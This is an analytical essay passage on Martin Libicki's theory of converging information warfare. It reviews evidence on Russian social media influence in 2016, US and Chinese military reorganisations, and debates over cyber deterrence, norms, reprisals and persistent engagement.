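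Gregory Eady, Tom Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) measured exposure to one part of the Russian effort in the 2016 American election, the fake social media accounts. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, they surveyed about 1,500 Americans several times during the campaign and linked their answers to the posts in their Twitter feeds. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to Russian accounts, and most exposure was among strong Republicans, few of whom needed persuading to oppose Clinton. In the last month, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

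Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result with later data. They followed 1,239 Democratic and Republican Twitter users for a month in late 2017 and found that interacting with the Russian accounts had no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour.

Neither study was an experiment, and neither covered Facebook or Instagram. An effect too small for a survey of this size to detect could still matter in a very close election. But together the studies make a large effect from the Twitter accounts unlikely, and they show why the number of people a campaign reached is a poor measure of its influence.

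They do not measure the effect of the leaked emails, which reached voters mostly through ordinary news coverage, leaving no obvious group of unexposed voters to compare with the rest. The leaks are the part of the 2016 campaign that best fits Libicki's argument, because they needed both hackers and publicity, whereas the fake accounts could operate without breaking into anything. The effect of the leaks is also the hardest to measure, which makes convergence difficult to test.

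### Libicki's advice to the United States

Libicki thought the United States should learn how combined campaigns work, but he did not want it to copy Russia. He wrote that working out how to harass another country's citizens one at a time did not seem an urgent American problem, or even a permissible one. Still, he thought that studying such campaigns might teach the country useful techniques and would make it harder to surprise. A credible ability to retaliate in kind might also sometimes be the only way to stop such a campaign without armed conflict.

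Libicki also called for serious thought about an "information warfare authority" that would bring together cyber operators, cyber spies, electronic warfare specialists, psychological operations staff and sometimes special forces, either in one organisation or through close coordination. He did so despite his doubts about Cyber Command's secrecy.

The US Air Force soon built something similar when it merged its cyber and intelligence formations into the Sixteenth Air Force in October 2019. The new command also took in electronic warfare, weather forecasting and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, psychological operations. It reached full operational capability in July 2020, according to Defense News' *Air Force information warfare command reaches critical milestone* (2020). One motive for the merger was administrative, as intelligence staff in the Air Force's cyber teams had answered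 to a different commander from the cyber operators beside them. This caused problems with oversight, according to Defense News' *With a new setup the Air Force hopes to improve information warfare* (2020).

*About Us*, a 16th Air Force web page archived in December 2022, described the organisation as the US Air Force's "Information Warfare Numbered Air Force". The current fact sheet, *Sixteenth Air Force (Air Forces Cyber)*, omits that phrase, though the organisation has kept most of its specialists. The fact sheet lists surveillance, weather, codebreaking, network defence and cyber operations. In September 2026 its parent organisation, Air Combat Command, was publicising its work on cyber defence.

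The US Army did nearly the reverse. General James McConville, then its chief of staff, announced that Army Cyber Command was "going to become an information warfare command" (Washington Examiner, *'We want to win the next war'*). A senior official at the command expected it to have the new name by 2028 (Defense Daily, *Army Cyber To Become Information Warfare Operations Command By 2028*). The Army still used the old name in an August 2026 order, according to MeriTalk. But the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told the Army secretary in March 2026 that its role was to integrate cyber operations, information operations and electronic warfare (Wills, 2026, *Secretary of the Army Reviews Future of Cyber Warfare*).

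In May 2025, the Army closed its only active-duty information operations command after 23 years. Task & Purpose's *Army shuts down its sole active-duty information operations command* linked the closure to a wider effort to spread such specialists across the force. New Theater Information Advantage Detachments were due to start work in 2026, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Army’s New Information Warfare Units to Launch in 2026*. Some members of Congress want an independent Cyber Force. Stassis (2026), in *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*, reported that it would also take at least a year to set up. A separate cyber service might make it harder to combine cyber operations with the other elements.

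China has partly undone the merger that Libicki cited. At the end of 2015 it created the Strategic Support Force, which contained its military space, cyber and electronic warfare units and some of its psychological operations staff. In April 2024 it dissolved that force and set up separate forces for aerospace, cyberspace and information support.

Neither mergers nor this break-up proves much about convergence. Governments reorganise to fix chains of command, win budgets or remove rivals, and a unit's new name may not change anyone's daily work. Specialists under one commander may still work separately, and separate agencies can cooperate when they have a reason to. Russia had no unified cyber command in February 2022, yet its hackers disabled the satellite modems just as its forces began jamming the radios.

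## What convergence means for deterrence

A country under attack has to decide how to respond, whether or not its enemy runs the campaign from a single command. It can try deterrence by punishment, threatening a reprisal that would harm the attacker more than the attack benefits it. *The Convergence of Information Warfare* gives three reasons why such threats are weak against information warfare.

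Nonlethality makes a campaign harder to deter because a violent reprisal looks excessive when nobody has been killed. Libicki doubted that countries would use force even if a campaign caused some damage and hurt a few people, and he found little precedent for answering propaganda with force. Ambiguity also weakens deterrence, because a government that doesn't know who is attacking it may have nobody to threaten. Persistence is a third problem. A campaign may have no clear end, and a state that starts one may be unable to promise credibly that it has stopped. This hurts the attacker too, since its victim has little reason to make concessions for a promise it can't trust.

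While the victim works out who is responsible, the harassment can become normal. The victim then has to use threats to make the attacker stop. Libicki considered this, known as compellence, much harder than deterrence. A state trying to deter an attack can wait for the other side to act, but once harassment is routine, the defender has to make the next move and risk escalation. The attacker also has to back down visibly, whereas a state that has been deterred can say it never planned to attack.

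Attackers can only guess at the threshold, the level of harm or type of act above which the victim will retaliate. It depends on personalities, domestic politics and pressure from other countries. A victim may tolerate harm that grows slowly, or lash out after one small increase. The threshold may also differ between elements of information warfare. People may shrug off foreign surveillance, and if jamming causes an accident, they may blame whoever chose to keep operating despite the risk. Libicki thought Russia's restraint in Ukraine before 2017 showed some awareness of such limits. Uncertainty about the threshold may deter a cautious attacker but leave a bolder one free to keep testing it.

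### The response to the DNC hack

In 2015 Admiral Michael Rogers, then head of US Cyber Command, told Congress that he needed more offensive capability to deter attacks. Libicki (2017) responded in *It Takes More than Offensive Capability to Have an Effective Cyberdeterrence Posture*, his testimony to the House Armed Services Committee on 1 March 2017. He argued that deterrence has four prerequisites. The United States must be able to identify the attacker, tell others which acts will bring reprisals, convince them that it will carry out its threats, and have the means to do so.

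Libicki thought the United States already had the means to deter attacks. Other countries credited it with Stuxnet and had read about its methods in the documents Edward Snowden leaked, and deterrence depended more on their beliefs about American capabilities than on the facts. But he noted that North Korea depends little on computers, that the laws of war rule out some targets, and that American hackers cannot respond quickly against a country whose systems they have never studied.

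Attribution had improved by late 2012, when the Secretary of Defense claimed that investigators traced two-thirds of incidents to their source, and private security firms had begun to publish their own findings. But Libicki expected hackers to hide better if being caught led to serious penalties. They had made little effort to hide because those who were caught faced few consequences. The government also explained its conclusions poorly, which matters because a reprisal looks like unprovoked aggression to anyone who doubts the evidence. The FBI used 140 words to justify its claim that North Korea had hacked Sony Pictures in 2014, and many readers found the two public reports on the DNC hack unsatisfactory.

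Credibility was a worse problem. The United States had responded to the DNC hack by increasing some sanctions and expelling some Russian diplomats, and members of the incoming administration then disparaged even that. Russia's leaders probably believed they had helped defeat a candidate they disliked, which mattered more to them than losing a few diplomatic posts. Libicki allowed that a mild response might have been wise, given the danger of a major confrontation. The United States might also have retaliated secretly, he acknowledged, but secret reprisals would do little to discourage other countries.

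Fear of escalation was part of the reason for the mild response. In *An Example of Deterrence in Cyberspace*, Schneier quotes an account of the White House discussions by the journalists Michael Isikoff and David Corn, and concludes that Russia's capabilities had deterred the United States from attacking it in cyberspace. But the account gives two reasons for the officials' reluctance, and only the first is evidence of deterrence. Some officials feared a growing cyber conflict, and others thought covert retaliation would contradict the American demand that Russia stop meddling.

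### Where to draw the line

Libicki focused mostly on thresholds, which he thought others had neglected. He considered the possible thresholds and found a problem with each.

| Possible threshold | His objection |
|---|---|
| Any breach of US computer crime law | People break it millions of times, and it covers espionage of a kind the United States relies on. Other countries could enforce their own laws abroad in the same way, including bans on criticising the government. |
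| The largest 2% of attacks | Nobody can count all attacks, so nobody can say where the top 2% begins. |
| Financial cost | Sony reported a cost of $35 million over two quarters, which left out much of the harm. The United States responded to that attack but not to an Iranian one on the casino company Las Vegas Sands that did about as much damage. |
| Harm to critical infrastructure | People try to stretch the category after an attack, as some did for Sony. |
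| A breach of the law of armed conflict | That law deals with destruction and injury, while most cyberattacks cost time and money. |
| Any harm above a very low level | The government would have to respond to minor attacks or lose credibility. If every attack brought the same punishment, attackers might as well do more damage. |

The DNC hack fits none of these well. It destroyed nothing, and few people had thought beforehand that the United States needed to warn others against stealing a political party's emails and posting them online. The Obama administration justified its response by appealing to political sovereignty, as it had appealed to freedom of speech after the attack on Sony. Libicki objected that deterrence works only if the attacker knows beforehand roughly which acts will draw a response.

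### A norm against the combination

The theft itself was ordinary espionage. Libicki told the committee that the United States would not have responded if the Russians had kept the stolen material to themselves. The theft became objectionable because they used the material to influence an election.

He had already proposed a rule for such cases. In *The DNC Hack*, a RAND commentary he wrote about two months before the 2016 election, he argued against a general ban on either cyberespionage or influencing elections. The first would forbid something that all states do. The second would apply to President Obama's statements against Brexit and would seem unfair to countries that don't hold elections. The norm would therefore have to prohibit combining cyberespionage with political interference. He thought many countries, perhaps including China, would tend to agree, but that Russia would be the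 main obstacle.

The proposed norm against combining espionage with foreign persuasion may be a better argument for convergence than anything in the 2017 article. States tolerate espionage and some kinds of foreign persuasion, so forbidding the combination makes sense only if it does more harm than the two do separately. But the norm is narrow, and would not have covered Russia's fake social media accounts, which needed no hacking. A state could also pass stolen files to an outside publisher, as Russia did with WikiLeaks, and its accusers would then have to prove the handover as well as the theft.

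Libicki preferred a norm to a red line because a norm binds the country that invokes it. After the theft of the OPM personnel files, the United States could have declared that a repeat would cross a red line, but it could not have claimed that a repeat would break a norm, because the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, had said that American spies would have done the same given the chance. By contrast, the United States persuaded China in 2015 to renounce hacking for commercial advantage, partly because it could plausibly say that it didn't do this itself. The weakness of norms is enforcement, because many countries can join in punishing a breach, but each can also leave the job to the others.

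In the commentary, Libicki also suggested pressing Russia's leaders to consider what the world would be like if the United States followed Russia's rules. They had more to fear from stolen secrets than the United States did, since hackers could expose their corruption and get around their censorship. But carrying out the implied threat would mean doing what the norm forbids. International law sometimes allows a victim to respond with acts that would otherwise be unlawful, so the threat need not be hypocritical, though onlookers might struggle to see the distinction.

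### How large a reprisal?

Even with an agreed rule, a government must choose a punishment. In *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, Libicki (2018) described what he called a deterrence scale. A reprisal must hurt the attacker more than the attack benefited it. It must also be small enough that the attacker believes the government would carry it out despite the risk of retaliation. Each hostile act therefore has a limited range of suitable reprisals.

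Uncertainty about effects narrows this range. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack is worth 40 units to the attacker, and that nobody would believe a threat to do more than 100 units of damage in return. If a missile strike does damage within 10 units of what its planners intend, they can aim for anything from 50 to 90 and be sure the damage will stay between 40 and 100. If a cyberattack may miss its intended effect by up to 25 units, they have to aim for between 65 and 75. If it may miss by up to 40, they can't be sure of staying within the range wherever they aim, because a cyberattack intended to do 70 units of damage could do 30 or 110.

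The traits of information warfare narrow the range further. If ambiguity leads the attacker to expect only an even chance of being identified and punished, the reprisal must exceed 80 units, since half of 80 is 40. If the campaign has killed nobody, the ceiling may also fall, say to 70. No reprisal is then both painful enough and believable, however predictable its effects.

The example is stricter than real life, because a government may accept some risk of missing the range, and an attacker may fear the worst. Libicki replied that anyone willing to challenge the United States is probably an optimist who will assume that a cyberattack won't do much. But he also noted that Iran's leaders assumed the worst in 1988, when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner. They took the mistake for the start of American intervention on Iraq's side, which helped persuade them to end their war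 with Iraq.

The United States also limited the cyberattacks it could threaten by renouncing attacks on critical infrastructure in peacetime and minor attacks such as defacing websites. In wartime, the threat of a cyberattack adds little to the threat of bombing. Drawing attention to cyberattacks could even backfire if an enemy concluded that the United States had chosen them in place of something worse. One possible exception is an attack aimed at a country's leaders, which could hurt them without causing public suffering that would help them justify retaliation.

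Libicki concluded that the United States should probably brandish cyberattacks only against aggression that comes through cyberspace. The two sides' actions are then easier to compare, and the aggressor's gains are as uncertain as its punishment.

Faesen, Sweijs and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful about small and middle powers. In *The Promises and Perils of a Minimum Cyber Deterrence Posture*, they argue that cyberattacks could let such countries inflict unacceptable damage on a much stronger state, as a small nuclear arsenal does. The two views are compatible, because Libicki was writing about the United States, which has many other ways to punish an enemy.

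In a combined campaign, Libicki's advice covers propaganda that depends on hacked accounts or stolen files, but it seems to leave out openly published propaganda and jamming from ordinary transmitters. The United States could threaten sanctions or a reply in kind for these, but an attacker could still shift its effort towards whichever element carried the smallest penalty. If the elements really form a whole, a threat that covers only one of them is poorly suited to deterring the campaign.

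### Managing it like crime

*Paradigms for Addressing Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) observes that the United States first took on such activity "within a militarized lens", setting up Cyber Command within the Defense Department in 2009. *The Convergence of Information Warfare* (2017) offers an alternative to punishment. Libicki did not rule out threatening force in extreme cases, but he thought the methods used against crime suited most information warfare better. Societies try to keep crime tolerable without expecting to defeat it, often by changing the conditions that make it easy.

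Libicki suggested countering cyberattacks by setting security standards, disconnecting industrial controls from outside networks, and requiring companies to share information about incidents, as they must after accidents. Controls on radio spectrum and transmitters would make jammers easier to identify. Limits on drones, surveillance cameras, and the collection and storage of personal data would leave spies with less to steal. This approach treats the campaign as unacceptable without committing the government to violence, and the measures work even when the attacker is unknown.

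These measures would be expensive and disruptive. Businesses make money from personal data, cameras help the police, and Libicki himself expected "fundamental and lasting changes" in people's daily lives. The people who would have to pay are often not the ones who would benefit. In a note to his 2018 article, Libicki imagined a private network whose owners would not spend $1 on protection, although the country's leaders would pay $2 to avoid the blame for an attack on it. The leaders may have no reliable way to improve the network's security with that money.

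He also proposed nothing aimed directly at propaganda. Collecting less data would make it harder to threaten people with exposure, but it would probably do little against ordinary persuasion, which seems to gain little from such data.

It is also unclear whether these measures can restrain a state. The police can arrest a local thief, but they can't reach Russian intelligence officers in Russia. The United States has indicted Chinese military hackers and Iranians, and Libicki saw an advantage in this because prosecutors can usually act without setting off a diplomatic crisis. But an indictment rarely leads to a trial while the suspect's government protects him.

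Better defences may not discourage a state either. In *Beyond Denial*, a report for the Stimson Center think tank, Siebens and Pytlak (2025) point out that when an attack fails, an army loses soldiers and equipment, while a hacker loses little and learns about the target's defences. This is a strong objection to relying on defence as a deterrent. It matters less to the crime model, which can succeed by reducing harm even if attempts continue.

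### Making trouble in order to trade it away

By 2022 Libicki was less hopeful about punishing states that broke the rules. In *Obnoxious Deterrence* (2022), he called the results of American penalties disappointing and found little evidence that they had permanently reduced malicious activity. Imposing penalties also put the United States in the role of a morally superior judge who must prove each case. Other countries did not accept this role, but they took advantage of the burden of proof.

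He therefore examined a different idea, in which the United States would itself carry out malicious activity in cyberspace and offer to stop if others stopped theirs. Despite the paper's title, much of this is compellence, because it aims to end what other states are already doing.

The activity would have to be obnoxious enough to make the other side negotiate, but not so valuable that the United States would refuse to give it up. Libicki thought these two conditions might make the plan largely unworkable. For example, helping Russians get around censorship, an idea from his 2016 commentary, would annoy Moscow, but many Americans would see it as support for free speech and object to trading it away.

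A successful trade would produce a symmetric agreement, in which both sides give up the same thing. Libicki thought this might be easier to enforce than President Biden's demand that Russia stop its citizens from hacking American infrastructure, which put the whole obligation on Russia. It might also be easier to enforce than the 2015 agreement with China, which he now called "pseudo-symmetric", presumably because the United States had renounced something it said it did not do. But even with a symmetric agreement, many of the old problems would return when someone broke it.

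Libicki called the approach "superficially attractive", which falls short of an endorsement, so his position changed only to a limited extent. In 2016 and 2017 he wanted the United States to lead by following rules and enforcing them. By 2022 he doubted that others would accept it as the enforcer, but he still favoured rules that bind both sides.

### Persistent engagement and stronger penalties

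The main American alternative to deterrence is persistent engagement, the policy of continually contesting opponents in their own networks. American hackers gather intelligence there and try to disrupt hostile operations before they reach their targets. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, its leading theorists, think states have tacitly agreed to compete hard in cyberspace while stopping short of armed conflict.

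The policy avoids many of the weaknesses Libicki found in deterrence. Nobody has to believe a threat or know where a threshold lies, and the government doesn't have to wait for a major attack before acting. It also suits opponents whose operations are continuous.

Libicki's work suggests some replies. *The Convergence of Information Warfare* argues that cyberattacks cannot put hackers out of action. At best, disruption delays them, though this could be valuable in the last weeks before an election. Intrusions can also alarm the other side, which may mistake espionage for preparation for an attack. Siebens and Pytlak make a similar point about operations that a government considers defensive. Faesen and colleagues add that the American posture encourages other states to develop and use offensive capabilities. Breaking into networks also does nothing to stop a jammer that no network controls,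 or propaganda that a state broadcasts openly.

The policy would not necessarily conflict with the norm Libicki proposed in 2016. American hackers could keep spying and disrupting operations without breaking that norm, as long as their government did not use what they stole to interfere in another country's politics.

Siebens and Pytlak want to return to deterrence, with clearer red lines and penalties that governments actually impose. They argue that vague thresholds encourage opponents to probe until they provoke a response. They want states to name the acts they aim to prevent, commit themselves through treaties and domestic laws, and respond to breaches with sanctions, indictments and other lawful measures. They consider this mainly a matter of political resolve. They also note that the most severe attacks remain rare, which may mean that fear of retaliation already deters them. Microsoft,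 which has an interest in governments discouraging attacks on its customers, funded their report.

Libicki could accept much of this, since he also wanted thresholds that others could know in advance. But he told Congress that the problems of American policy were "not ones of weakness but wisdom", especially in deciding where to draw the line. More resolve doesn't help a government decide which mixture of theft, rumour and jamming deserves punishment. In the RAND commentary he added that sanctions lose force with use, because a country that imposes them for one offence has fewer left for the next. The record since then gives him some support. The United States has imposed cyber sanctions on hundreds of people and organisations since 2015, and Siebens and Pytlak acknowledge that publicly accused countries do not appear to have changed their behaviour much. They blame inconsistent enforcement,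 while Libicki questions the whole approach in his 2022 paper. The evidence does not settle which is right, because no government has yet applied penalties as consistently as Siebens and Pytlak propose. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, also describe the effectiveness of cyber deterrence as contested.

American policy moved towards penalties in 2025. Sean Cairncross, the new National Cyber Director, told senators at his confirmation hearing that the United States must raise the cost and risk for attackers. By October, a draft of the 2026 defence bill directed the Secretary of Defense to develop a strategy for credibly deterring cyberattacks, especially those on infrastructure that the armed forces depend on. Libicki had said in 2017 that this focus on cyberspace would have to widen to information warfare as a whole.
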